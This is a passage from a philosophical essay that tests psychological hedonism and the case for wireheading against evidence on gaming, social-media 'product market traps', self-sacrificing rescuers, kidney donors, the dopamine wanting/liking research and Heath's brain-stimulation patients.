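Easier access has the same effect as a lower price. Someone who would enjoy a small bet but won't drive two hours to a casino may place one on a phone. In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept most states from allowing sports betting. Much of the later growth in revenue probably came from people who would have bet earlier if they could have done so legally at home.

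A share can also rise because the alternatives get worse, as they did for the soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam. A product that everybody thinks inferior can even take the whole market. Stafford, in *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, retells an example that Tom Slee adapted from the economist George Akerlof. Buyers would pay up to $14,000 for a reliable used car and $10,000 for one with hidden faults, and owners won't sell for less than those prices. The buyers can't tell the cars apart. If they think half the cars are reliable, they might offer $12,000, but no owner of a reliable car will sell for that. The buyers then realise that any car they can get for $12,000 must be faulty, so they offer $10,000. Faulty cars end up with 100 per cent of sales, even though every buyer would pay up to $4,000 more for a reliable one.

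Advertising can raise a product's market share by telling people the product exists, or by persuading them that it is safer or more fashionable than they had thought. Habit can raise it without any outside change, as in the hypothetical population where anyone who chooses an option once keeps choosing it. The product stays the same throughout, though an observer might think it was getting better.

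People may also have more free time, or may join in because their friends have joined. Economists have studied both causes in some detail.

### Better games or more free time?

Aguiar and colleagues studied men aged 21 to 30, excluding full-time students under 25, using the American Time Use Survey, in which people record everything they did the previous day. Between 2004–07 and 2014–17, these men's recreational computing, which includes games, social media and browsing, rose from 3.3 to 6.1 hours a week. Meanwhile, their work fell by 1.8 hours a week and their leisure rose by 2.3. So they might have played more because the games were better, or because they had more free time.

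To separate the two explanations, the researchers first estimated how men use extra free time when the games stay the same. They grouped the men by education, industry, region and period. Free time differed between these groups partly because the Great Recession destroyed more jobs in some industries and states than in others. The researchers assumed that such differences in the job market give men more free time without making them fonder of games.

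Aguiar and colleagues found that when total leisure was 1 per cent higher, recreational computing was about 2.5 per cent higher, while leisure spent on eating, sleeping and personal care was only about 0.76 per cent higher. They call computing a "leisure luxury" for young men, by analogy with luxury goods, on which people spend a growing share of their money as they get richer.

The next step was to predict how much computing should have grown from extra free time alone. For this they needed an activity whose quality had not changed, and they chose eating, sleeping and personal care. The men's leisure time on these had risen by 6.7 per cent. Computing responds about 3.3 times as strongly to free time (2.48 ÷ 0.76), so it should have risen by:

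3.3 × 6.7% ≈ 22%

Computing time actually rose by 60 per cent. The researchers attribute the 38 points that extra free time doesn't explain to better technology. These are logarithmic percentages, which can be added together. In hours, extra free time alone would have raised computing from 3.3 to about 4.1 hours a week, and better technology would account for the rest of the rise to 6.1.

The estimate of 38 is imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 15 points. But a simpler comparison also suggests that more free time can't be the whole explanation. The men's total leisure rose, but their computing time rose by more, so they spent less time on all other leisure activities combined.

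This is probably the best evidence for the proponent's premise that people choose these options more as they improve. But "better technology" here means any change in gaming that free time doesn't explain, so a general shift in young men's tastes towards games would look exactly like an improvement in the games. The researchers also say their data can't show whether games are habit-forming, so they leave habit out of the model.

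The results for older men suggest that this matters. Men aged 31 to 55 could buy the same games and computers, but their recreational computing stayed at 2.1 hours a week. Taken literally, the estimate for this group means that computer leisure became about 8 per cent worse, though the figure is not statistically distinguishable from no change. It is implausible that consoles got worse in those years. The method seems to measure how much more each group was drawn to computers, for whatever reason.

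How the games improved also matters. Aguiar and colleagues point out that in the mid-2000s people began moving their social lives online, especially their gaming. New consoles let players interact over the internet, and World of Warcraft had 10 million monthly subscribers by 2010. If young men played more because they could now play with their friends, part of what improved was the chance to spend time together, and the trend is poor evidence that they wanted only the rewarding feeling.

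The amounts of time were modest, too. On any given day, 30 per cent of the young men did some recreational computing, up from 23 per cent. Computing grew by 2.7 hours a week while television and films fell by 1.6, so more than half the growth may have replaced other screen time. Eating, sleeping and personal care rose by 1.7 hours, more than the net increase of 1.1 hours in screen time, although part of that rise may come from how the survey records sleep.

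Aguiar and colleagues estimate that improvements in computer leisure reduced the men's working hours by about 2 per cent, nearly half of the decline over the period. The men did trade some income for games, but they still worked almost 37 hours a week in 2014–17 and played for about four. Predicting from this what they would do if offered a lifetime of perfect pleasure would be a very large extrapolation.

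### Users who would pay to lose the product

Economists usually assume that if people choose a product freely, they are better off because it exists. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this assumption for TikTok and Instagram by asking students how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks.

The students had a reason to answer honestly. A computer would generate an offer for one randomly selected student at each university. If the offer was higher than the smallest amount the student had agreed to accept, the student would deactivate their account and receive the full offer. Otherwise they would keep the account and get nothing. A student who asked for more than they needed would therefore gain nothing and might miss an offer they would have liked.

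The researchers asked about three situations. In the first, the student would quit alone. In the second, the researchers would already have asked all the other participating students at the university to quit in return for payment. In the third, the student would decide whether everyone taking part, including themselves, should quit together. Students who favoured this could say how much money they would give up to make it happen. The table gives average answers from users of each platform.

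| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Quit alone | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| Quit after the others have been asked to | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| Everyone taking part quits together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The top row implies that TikTok is worth $55 a month to the average user, while the bottom row implies that the same user would be better off if nobody had it. Both can be true if being left out makes the user worse off. If a month in which nobody has TikTok counts as zero, the average user values a month in which everybody has it at −$24. They would need $55 to be the only one without it, so they must value that at −24 − 55 = −$79. They use TikTok because it is much better than being left out, but both are worse than a world in which it doesn't exist.

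Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to quit. The most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they would rather live without was the fear of missing out. For comparison, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps, which people can give up without feeling left out. Users wanted a large payment to lose these apps even if everyone else lost them too, so the results for TikTok and Instagram don't seem to come just from how the questions were asked.

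The exact amounts call for caution. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the platforms more. The mass deactivation would have gone ahead only if two thirds of the students at a university had joined, which never happened. But students in the Instagram and maps experiments put the chance of recruiting that many at about 45 per cent, so they thought it could happen. The median Instagram user also differed from the average, and would have needed to be paid about $10 to agree to everyone quitting.

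The study undermines the inference from market share to preference. Each person who joins a platform makes staying away worse for the others, so the share of people using it can keep rising while its users become steadily less happy that it exists. Someone who forecast from this trend that people would end up with what they most want could be badly wrong. The study doesn't refute psychological hedonism, though, because being left out feels bad, and Anna, the pure hedonist, would stay on TikTok to avoid that feeling.

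### When pleasure has a maximum

Even if an option's market share rises only because the option gives people more pleasure, the extrapolation can still fail. If pleasure adds to an option's value only up to a maximum, a better device may never be good enough for people to choose it. Both sides of the LessWrong exchange had accepted this by the end.

As an example, let p be the strength of the pleasure from a wirehead device, and suppose that it contributes this much to how good a person considers their life:

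50 × (1 − e^(−p/50))

The contribution is about 9 when p is 10, about 40 when p is 80, and about 49 when p is 200. Further increases add less and less, and the total never reaches 50.

If Carla accepted the device, she would lose other things worth 40 to her, such as friendships and work. She refuses the early models but accepts once p passes about 80. David may enjoy pleasure exactly as much as Carla does, but he would lose 60. He refuses every model, however strong, because pleasure can add at most 50 to his life.

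In each of two imaginary towns, 20 per cent of people have less to lose, with losses spread evenly between 0 and 30. Everyone else is like Carla in one town and like David in the other. As the device improves, the share of people who accept it changes as follows.

| Strength of pleasure (p) | Carla's town | David's town |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 6% |
| 20 | 11% | 11% |
| 40 | 18% | 18% |
| 60 | 20% | 20% |
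| 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 90 | 100% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 20% |

The share of people who accept is the same in both towns until p passes 80. A forecaster who saw the share triple between strengths of 10 and 40 might predict that everyone would eventually accept, and would be wrong about David's town. One who saw growth stop at 20 per cent might predict that the share would stay there, and would be wrong about Carla's. The people who accept early have the least to lose, and their choices don't show how much the others would need.

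It would be more useful to ask people who refuse the device how much compensation they would need to accept it. When p is 10, Carla would want compensation worth about 31, and David about 51. As the device improves, Carla's figure falls to zero, while David's levels off at 10. Experiments with payments like those in the social media studies could in principle reveal this difference long before the shares diverged. Nobody has collected such figures for a series of improving wirehead options.

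A manufacturer could also win David over by reducing what he has to give up. If a new design let him keep some of his friendships and work, so that his loss fell from 60 to 45, he would accept it once p passed about 115. Many real products have spread similarly. A phone game, for example, fits into a bus ride. This kind of growth supports the critic, since products wouldn't need to fit around the rest of people's lives if people didn't care about it.

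### Products that companies design for habit

The historian David Courtwright gives the proponent a stronger argument than the rising market share alone, because he offers a reason to expect the rise to continue. In *The Age of Addiction* (2019), he describes "limbic capitalism", in which businesses design and sell products that encourage excessive consumption and addiction. The name refers to the limbic system, a set of brain structures involved in emotion and motivation. His examples include drugs, processed food, gambling machines and digital media. He argues that companies deliberately made these products hard to resist by learning what kept customers coming back and making more of it.

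The essay *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* applies similar reasoning to games. If people are free to play, the market will supply the most engaging games that can be sold, however harmful they are to the keenest players. It mentions at least three people who died after playing online for days without rest, and asks how a game can become so absorbing that someone who has played for 57 hours would choose another hour over food or sleep.

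This version of the argument doesn't depend on any one trend. It can hold even if smoking declines, as long as companies keep looking for replacements. It also weakens the critic's point that each product hooks only a small minority. Someone who has no interest in heroin or World of Warcraft may still be unable to put down a betting app. Companies only have to find one such product for each person, and with enough time and data they might do that for nearly everybody.

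That seems quite possible. But companies compete for sales and attention, which they can increase without giving anyone more pleasure. A product that causes a craving will sell well whether or not people enjoy it much. In *Product market traps in social media*, their 2026 summary of the research, Bursztyn and colleagues write that a company can also raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. In an example from their original paper, messages from Android phones appear on iPhones in green bubbles instead of blue, which may lead people to buy an iPhone to avoid the stigma. If competition selects for whatever people keep using, the product that eventually wins need not resemble the proponent's perfected heroin, and its success wouldn't show that people value pleasure above all.

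People also respond to these products collectively. Companies refined and marketed cigarettes to encourage habitual use, but the share of American adults who smoke has fallen by more than two thirds since 1965. Smokers learned that smoking causes cancer, governments raised taxes, and employers and restaurants banned smoking indoors. So the conditions in which a habit-forming product first spreads may not last.

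Even if every such effort failed and everyone ended up using a wirehead device, it wouldn't follow that they had wanted this. Suppose 35 of the 60 David stands to lose comes from his friends' company, and he loses the friends who accept the device whether or not he accepts it too. If 20 per cent of them accept, he has already lost 7 and has 53 left to lose, so he still refuses every model. If 30 per cent accept, he has only 49.5 left, and he will accept a strong enough device. The same is true of everyone like him, and once they have all accepted, anyone who gave up the device would return to only 25. The whole town would then be wireheaded, and David and most of his neighbours would have a little under 50 each, down from 60 before anyone invented the device.

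## What does giving one's life for another show about human values?

Psychological hedonism is a theory about everyone, so one person who knowingly gave up pleasure on balance for somebody else's sake would make it false, however unusual that person was. People who die for others are therefore the right kind of example for the critic to use. A trend in market share can't refute the theory, because a hedonist can explain a rise as easily as a fall.

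People give their lives for others too rarely for it to show what most people value. The Carnegie Hero Fund gives medals to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to an extraordinary degree to save someone. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, 94 people received one in 2016, about one for every four million residents, and 12 of them had died. If the 0.2 per cent of Americans who use heroin are too few to show what humans in general want, so are the medallists.

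The two minorities differ because many people who never use heroin could get it if they tried, while few people ever come across a burning car with someone trapped inside. Nobody knows what fraction of those who do would climb in, so we can infer little from the number of medals about how many people would risk their lives.

### The soldier and the grenade

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) discusses a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. The entry is about psychological egoism, the view that each person ultimately aims only at their own welfare. Psychological hedonism is the version of egoism that equates welfare with pleasure, so any counterexample to egoism is also a counterexample to hedonism.

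An egoist might reply that the soldier did what he most wanted and was therefore serving his own interests. This makes egoism true by definition. It also implies that he was no less selfish than a soldier who pushes a comrade onto the grenade, since that soldier also does what he most wants.

To make a factual claim about why the soldier jumped, a hedonist has to name the pleasure he expected or the pain he avoided. The usual candidate is the unbearable guilt he might have expected to feel if he let the others die. Suppose that without guilt the rest of his life would contain 1,000 units of pleasure on balance, and that death counts as 0. If guilt would reduce that total by G, staying back is worth 1,000 − G, and a soldier who cares only about pleasure jumps only if he expects G to be greater than 1,000. He must expect to feel so guilty that he would be better off dead. Some soldiers may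 have expected this, but it is a lot to assume about all of them.

Guilt explains risky rescues much more easily. Twelve of the 94 medallists died, or about 13 per cent. A hedonist facing that risk would expect to keep 870 of the 1,000 units, and would attempt the rescue if staying back caused more than 130 units of guilt. The figure is only an illustration, because the medallists aren't a fair sample of rescuers and few of them can have known their odds. But risking one's life is much weaker evidence against hedonism than accepting certain death.

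Pride explains the soldier's choice poorly, because he has only a few seconds to enjoy it. A belief in heaven would explain it better. In *Psychological Egoism*, Feinberg (1978) finds it incredible that Christian martyrs were pursuing their own pleasure by facing the lions. But a martyr who expected eternal bliss could have been as pure a hedonist as Anna. Feinberg's other example is Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who set themselves on fire and threw themselves at German tanks. Their choice is harder for a hedonist to explain, at least if they expected nothing after death.

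The soldiers at Stalingrad were also trying to kill people. Feinberg argues that people have sacrificed themselves to harm others about as often as to help them, and that malice of this kind is no more selfish than kindness. If so, the values people show by sacrificing themselves need not be admirable.

### Lincoln and the pigs

The guilt explanation seems to assume that the soldier cared about the others, since otherwise he would have little reason to feel guilty about their deaths. Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop, argued in a sermon published in 1726 that pleasure comes from getting something we already wanted, so the pleasure can't be all we wanted. His example was that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because we have an appetite for food.

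Feinberg applies this argument to a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish when they passed a sow whose piglets were about to drown in a swamp. Lincoln stopped the coach, pulled the piglets out, and said he had done it for his own peace of mind. Feinberg answers that saving the pigs could not have brought Lincoln any peace if he had been indifferent to them. He borrows William James's comparison to an ocean liner, which burns coal throughout an Atlantic crossing, though nobody thinks this is the purpose of the voyage.

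The comparison shows that a feeling can accompany every good deed without being its aim. But Butler's argument doesn't show that relief always depends on an earlier concern for someone. A person afraid of spiders feels relieved when a friend removes one, without caring what happens to the spider. Perhaps the sow's squealing affected Lincoln in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another possibility, that someone who enjoys helping may be enjoying the power it gives them.

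The spider example also gives us a way to test Lincoln's motive. A person with the phobia would be just as happy to leave the room. If Lincoln wanted only peace of mind, he should have been just as happy with something that made him forget the pigs.

Feinberg also argues against the idea that people want only satisfaction. Satisfaction comes from fulfilling a desire, so if people's only desire is for satisfaction, the question of what would satisfy them repeats forever. He imagines a man called Jones who has no interest in art, sport, knowledge or other people and wants only to be happy. Nothing Jones does will make him happy, because there is nothing else he wants.

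Both arguments assume that satisfaction comes only from getting something else one wanted. The proponent's definition of wireheading included directly producing the feeling of having one's wants met. If a device could do that, Jones would have something definite to want, and it would suit him ideally. Feinberg may be right about how people find happiness now, but his arguments don't show that nobody could want such a device for the feeling alone.

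### Watching a stranger receive shocks

In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested whether people would still help someone who was suffering if they could easily walk away. Forty-four female students watched another student who appeared to be receiving electric shocks, and could then take the remaining shocks in her place. The researchers varied how much empathy the women felt and how easily they could stop watching if they didn't help.

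Someone who helps only to end their own distress should help less when they can easily leave, but leaving does not satisfy someone who wants the other person's suffering to stop. In-Mind's *Altruism* describes more than half a dozen experiments that varied how easily participants could leave. Participants who felt little empathy helped less when leaving was easy, as a hedonist would expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, being able to leave easily did not reduce helping among those who felt a lot of empathy.

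Batson also tested other selfish explanations, including guilt and pride. If empathic people help to avoid disapproval, they should help less when nobody will find out. If they help to avoid guilt, they should help less after learning that few others have volunteered, since that gives them an excuse. Neither change reduced helping. If they help to feel good about themselves, they should be happier when they are the ones who helped. But their mood depended on whether the other person still needed help, regardless of who provided it.

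Batson's experiments are fairly good evidence against hedonism, because participants could selfishly leave the room instead of helping the victim, and many didn't. One objection is that participants may expect to keep thinking about the victim after they leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a later experiment addressed this objection and that its results favoured Batson's view.

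Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson think that egoism is false, but in *Unto Others* (1998) they argued that selfish explanations could still account for Batson's results. Whatever people do, a hedonist can suggest some further feeling they might have expected, such as a kind of relief that only helping brings. Each suggestion is testable, but the hedonist can always offer another, so behaviour alone can't settle the matter.

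Sober and Wilson argue from evolution. If a parent helps a child only to relieve their own distress, three steps have to work. The child's suffering must upset the parent, it must upset them enough to act, and they must believe that helping is the best way to feel better. If each step worked 95 per cent of the time, independently, the parent would help about 86 per cent of the time. A parent who directly wants the child to do well needs fewer steps. Sober and Wilson infer that natural selection probably gave parents this direct desire, perhaps alongside the selfish mechanism.

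But a direct desire can also fail because it may be too weak, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If it outweighed the parent's other desires only 80 per cent of the time, the selfish parent would be more reliable. Nobody knows the real figures, so the evolutionary argument only modestly supports the claim that parents care about their children for the children's own sake.

### Seeing oneself in other people

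In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), Cialdini, Brown and colleagues objected that Batson had ruled out selfish motives one at a time, in different situations, so a motive that plays no part in one experiment may explain the helping in another. They also proposed a new explanation, oneness. When people feel close to someone, they see part of themselves in that person, so helping that person is partly helping themselves.

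They tested this with questionnaires in three studies, of 90, 74 and 263 students. Each student described a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative, and then imagined that this person had just been evicted. The students chose how much help they would give, from nothing or an apartment guide to a rent-free home, and rated their sympathy and their sense of oneness with the person. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them which of seven pairs of overlapping circles best represented the relationship, and how much they would use the word "we" to describe it. Other students instead imagined that the person had died and left two orphans, or needed to make a phone call.

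Sympathy predicted helping until the researchers took oneness into account. In the first study, oneness explained 30 per cent of the variation in helping that no other measure explained, and sympathy explained less than 0.5 per cent. The pattern was similar in the other two studies, and it held even among students who had described a near stranger.

None of these students helped anyone, whereas Batson's students had agreed to take shocks they believed were real. The circles may also measure little more than how close a relationship is, and people have many reasons to do more for a sister than for someone they recognise from class.

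Even if Cialdini and colleagues are right, their explanation doesn't support hedonism. They call oneness "nonaltruistic" rather than egoistic because they think the distinction between selfish and selfless no longer applies when people feel at one with each other. They also say people don't confuse their own bodies with anyone else's. A woman who dies for her brother because she sees herself in him still wants him to go on living after her own experiences have ended, and none of her pleasure depends on whether he does.

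### Rescuers who say they didn't think

Rescuers may act without deliberating, in which case neither guilt nor concern for others would explain what they do. For *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) collected press interviews in which 51 Carnegie medallists described their decision to act. For comparison, they used statements from people who had followed their intuition or reasoned carefully on some other occasion. Several hundred online participants rated the statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). A computer program also checked the statements for words about self-restraint.

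| Statements | Average rating | Share containing words of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 51 Carnegie medallists | 2.61 | 13.5% |
| 25 intuitive decisions | 2.84 | 8% |
| 25 reasoned decisions | 6.23 | 40% |

The medallists' statements were about as intuitive as those of people who had followed their intuition. Lack of time to think doesn't fully explain this. Other participants estimated that in 36 of the 51 cases the rescuer had at least a minute before it would have been too late, and rescuers with more time didn't describe more deliberate decisions.

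These accounts come from newspaper interviews, and heroes have reason to sound modest when they talk to reporters. Rand and Epstein acknowledge that the medallists' descriptions may not match what went through their minds. In-Mind and the proponent on LessWrong both object that people often don't know their ultimate goals or won't reveal them. At least one medallist did consider the danger. Kermit Kubitz, who was 60, tackled a man who had just stabbed a girl in a bakery. He called it instinct, but he also remembered thinking that the man might kill him too.

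If the medallists are right about themselves, they probably didn't act to avoid years of guilt, since they would hardly have had it in mind. But a truly automatic rescue might be no better evidence of what someone values than pulling a hand away from a hot stove. Rand and Epstein suggest that helping usually benefits the helper in everyday life, so people make a habit of it, and the habit sometimes carries over to situations where helping could kill them.

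The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that how a desire began doesn't settle what it is a desire for. A hedonist could say that a rescuer's habit of helping began with rewards, but a rescuer who learned to help because it brought praise may now simply want the other person to live. If so, psychological hedonism is false of that rescuer.

Some people also train themselves to act without hesitation when others need help. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* describes the testimony of Darryn Frost, one of the men who confronted an attacker near London Bridge in 2019. Frost grew up in South Africa under apartheid and said he had taught himself to override his fear when someone else was in need. Such training is a deliberate choice, so it is better evidence of a person's values than a reflex they happen to have.

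### Giving a kidney to a stranger

People who give a kidney to a stranger have plenty of time to consider the decision. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* cites an estimate that more than 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and about 4,000 in the United States donated this way between 2001 and 2022. The reasons they give range from religious faith to an explicitly utilitarian wish to do the most good.

Praise and guilt seem unlikely to explain all of these donations. Italian law keeps donor and recipient strictly anonymous, according to *Ethical Issues in Living Donor Kidney Transplantation*, so a donor there can't look forward to the recipient's thanks. Hardly anyone blames people for keeping both their kidneys, so a donor who acted from guilt would have to feel guilty about something most people never worry about. Pride is a more plausible motive here than in the soldier's case, because a donor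 normally survives and may take pleasure in the donation for decades.

*Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* compared 29 kidney donors with 28 other people and found that the donors' brain responses to someone else's distress were more like their responses to their own. A hedonist could say that donors give a kidney because other people's suffering hurts them more and they want to stop the hurt. But the stranger isn't in front of them, and most of us manage not to think about patients waiting for a kidney. A donor who wanted only to feel better could presumably try that before having an operation.

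Kidney donors may not have unusual values. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, gave questionnaires to 61 donors and 58 similar people who hadn't donated. The donors were more concerned about harm, but contrary to the researchers' predictions, the two groups did not differ in their basic values. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a small difference. If the result is right, though, many people who would never give up a kidney may care about much the same things as donors do, and we couldn't conclude that donors' values are rare just because few people donate.

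### Saying that one would die for a group

The psychologist William Swann and his colleagues have studied willingness to die by asking people about it. *Cognitive Inflexibility Predicts Extremist Attitudes* used two of their measures with British participants. In one, participants rated how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their life to save another group member. In the other, they imagined a runaway trolley about to kill five group members and said whether they would jump to their death in front of it to save them.

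Swann studies identity fusion, a visceral feeling of oneness with a group. In the six studies in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice?*, fusion predicted support for fighting and dying for a cause better than sacred values or moral convictions did. *The Radicalization of Brexit Activists* found that fused activists were more likely than others to say they would die to save one fellow activist, even when they could save five opponents instead.

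All of these choices are hypothetical. People risk nothing by agreeing with a statement about dying, and they may enjoy thinking of themselves as willing to do it, so Anna could agree as readily as anyone. Rand and Epstein doubt that such answers have much to do with what people do in real emergencies. Swann's studies are better evidence of who admires self-sacrifice than of who would actually sacrifice themselves.

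Fusion can be interpreted the same way as Cialdini's oneness. *Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* argues that fusion drives costly behaviour because it blurs the distinction between helping the group and helping oneself. But someone who dies for a group they regard as part of themselves won't be alive to enjoy its survival, so fusion doesn't make them a hedonist either.

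### What a hedonist would have to add

The ideal counterexample to hedonism would be a person who had time to think, was certain they would die, expected no afterlife, and could have walked away without guilt or blame. None of these studies includes such a person. Most of the Carnegie medallists survived, the kidney donors expected to live, Batson's students risked only shocks, and Swann's participants only filled in questionnaires.

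A hedonist can therefore explain each case, but needs a different hidden feeling for different people. Feinberg concedes that suspecting self-deception every time isn't illogical, but objects that nobody has supplied the evidence needed for so sweeping a claim. Suppose each of the 94 medallists was 95 per cent likely to have acted for some hidden reward. If the cases were independent, the chance that all 94 did would be 0.95⁹⁴, or less than 1 per cent. They aren't independent, because if hedonism is true, it is true of every rescuer. But then the hedonist needs evidence for the general theory, and showing that each rescuer might have had a selfish motive isn't enough.

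That evidence would have to show that concern for others depends on its rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, if it does, desires to help should fade once they stop serving the helper's own welfare, but adds that nobody has produced evidence that they do. Psychological hedonism also predicts that the soldier would let the others die if he could take a pill that erased all memory of the grenade and left him free of guilt. Anyone who doubts that every such soldier would do this has a reason to reject the theory, though that doubt is a judgement about an imaginary case and not a proof.

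The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a more cautious position, which he called predominant egoism. It holds that people act unselfishly only rarely, and mostly when they give up little and others gain a lot, or when they are helping friends, family or a favourite cause. This allows for exceptions such as dying for a stranger. Someone who retreats to this position gives up the claim that people value only pleasure, but can still say that people usually choose pleasure over other things.

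Someone who would give his life for others might still accept a wirehead device. The soldier who threw himself on the grenade gave up his future pleasure because others would have died otherwise. If nobody had needed saving and the device harmed no one he cared about, he might have used it as readily as Ben would take a drug that left his family and work untouched.

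## Can people choose what they do not value?

The proponent on LessWrong assumed that people who keep choosing heroin value what it gives them. But if smokers who say they barely enjoy cigarettes are right, people sometimes choose things they don't value, and their choices can make pleasure look more important to them than it is.

### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine caused the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe how experiments on rats changed their minds. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and rats do much the same. Berridge used these expressions to measure liking, so the rats didn't have to press a lever or do any other work.

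Experiments on rats suggest that dopamine does not cause pleasure. When researchers destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in rats' main reward areas, the rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when an experimenter put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips, a sign of pleasure, as normal rats do. In later experiments, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly but did not make them like it more.

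Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine produces wanting, the motivation to get something, and that liking, the pleasure of having it, depends on different brain circuits. Studies of people fit this fairly well. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate milkshakes as highly as other people do. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that when people took amphetamine or L-DOPA, which both raise dopamine, the surge was closely related to how much more of the drug they wanted, but only weakly to how much they liked it.

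Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on these findings. They argue that repeated doses make some people's dopamine systems more reactive to the drug and to anything that reminds them of it, and that this change can last for years after the last dose. As a result, these people want the drug more, while the pleasure it gives them may stay the same or decline. In one ten-year study, people who developed a drinking disorder came to want alcohol more, but their liking for it stayed high and stable. Their growing desire didn't come from growing pleasure, though they were still choosing something they liked.

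In a more extreme case, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered salt water and one that delivered a dose of cocaine too small to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and insisted that they pressed them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An observer would infer from their choices a preference for cocaine that the users denied. The experiment gives no evidence that they felt a pleasure too faint to notice, though a hedonist could suppose that they did.

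Researchers have even made rats want something painful, by stimulating a part of the brain called the amygdala whenever the rats met a rod that gave electric shocks. The rats kept returning to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it. *Wanting what hurts*, a 2025 study of this effect, compares it with addiction but notes that no addicted person has received such stimulation. Robinson and Berridge think people can want something they don't like at all only in a few extreme cases.

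Scott Alexander's 2010 essay brought this research into the LessWrong debate. He argued that if electrodes stimulate wanting, someone could go to great trouble to find a surgeon willing to wirehead them, and end up desperate to keep the current on without being happy. Luke Muehlhauser went further in his 2011 LessWrong post *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, arguing that because wanting and liking can occur separately, we desire more than pleasure.

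That conclusion is true, but only in a weak sense. If a craving leads someone to choose a dose they can't feel, pleasure is not the only thing that motivates people. But a craving for cocaine is very different from the concern for others that the critic had in mind. A hedonist could fall back on saying that people value only pleasure and that cravings are a malfunction. The proponent can't easily say this, because it concedes that choices don't always show what people value. A better reply, from one of Muehlhauser's readers, is that a proper device would stimulate wanting as well as liking. The proponent's definition of wireheading, which covered every rewarding feeling, already allowed for this.

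Heroin is a harder case for Alexander's argument than electrodes. He associates liking with the brain's own opioids, which heroin imitates, so heroin may act on pleasure more directly. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026), Robinson and Berridge discuss a study in which heroin gave dependent users a euphoric high without measurable release of dopamine. They reply that the users had taken methadone, a substitute opioid, until the day before, which could have masked the response. They add that the scans are insensitive. Another study found a change of only 8 to 9 per cent after morphine, which they think could reflect a nearly fivefold rise in dopamine.

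Even if the theory is right about what causes the craving, many people who take heroin the first few times are probably choosing a pleasure they do feel. The theory casts more doubt on what their later choices reveal, once the drug has made them want it more.

### Patients who held the switch

Robert Heath's patients at Tulane came closer to literal wireheading than any drug user. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* describes a man known as B-19, who agreed to take part while in police custody for possessing marijuana. Heath gave him a button that stimulated several regions of his brain. In one three-hour period, B-19 stimulated his septal area, deep in the front of the brain, 1,200 times, or about once every nine seconds. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and he protested whenever someone took the device away.

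B-19 is the proponent's best human case, since he both pressed the button and said he enjoyed it. But the number of presses doesn't show what he would have given up for the button, and the same was true of Olds and Milner's rats. He was also something like a prisoner, and we have only Heath's account of what he said.

In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath reported on two other patients and concluded that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One of them, who had epilepsy, pressed most often to stimulate a site where the current made him feel that he was about to recall a memory. He never quite recalled it, which frustrated him.

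*When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes another of Heath's experiments, in which a 35-year-old man had a lever and a button connected to electrodes in eight parts of his brain. The researchers had labelled each electrode "rewarding" or "aversive". If researchers call an electrode "rewarding" whenever a patient is eager to press for it, the label doesn't tell us whether the stimulation feels good.

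*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes the clearest case of doubtful pleasure, a 48-year-old woman. Surgeons had placed an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the current produced erotic sensations. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the clinical details. At the worst times she used the stimulator all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Later, while using it heavily, she had anxiety attacks and was almost completely inactive.

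At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back. Like the fruit shopper's two purchases, her requests fit no single ranking, and we can't tell from them which ones reflected what she cared about. This is also only one case, and her doctors published it because it was unusual.

Medicines have had similar effects on many more people. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45 per cent of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may experience strong new urges, which for some become compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or pursuit of sex. Some patients also take far more L-DOPA than their doctors prescribe, although they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. If a patient starts gambling compulsively soon after a new prescription, hardly anyone would say that his choices show how much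 he values gambling.

### Paying for fewer options

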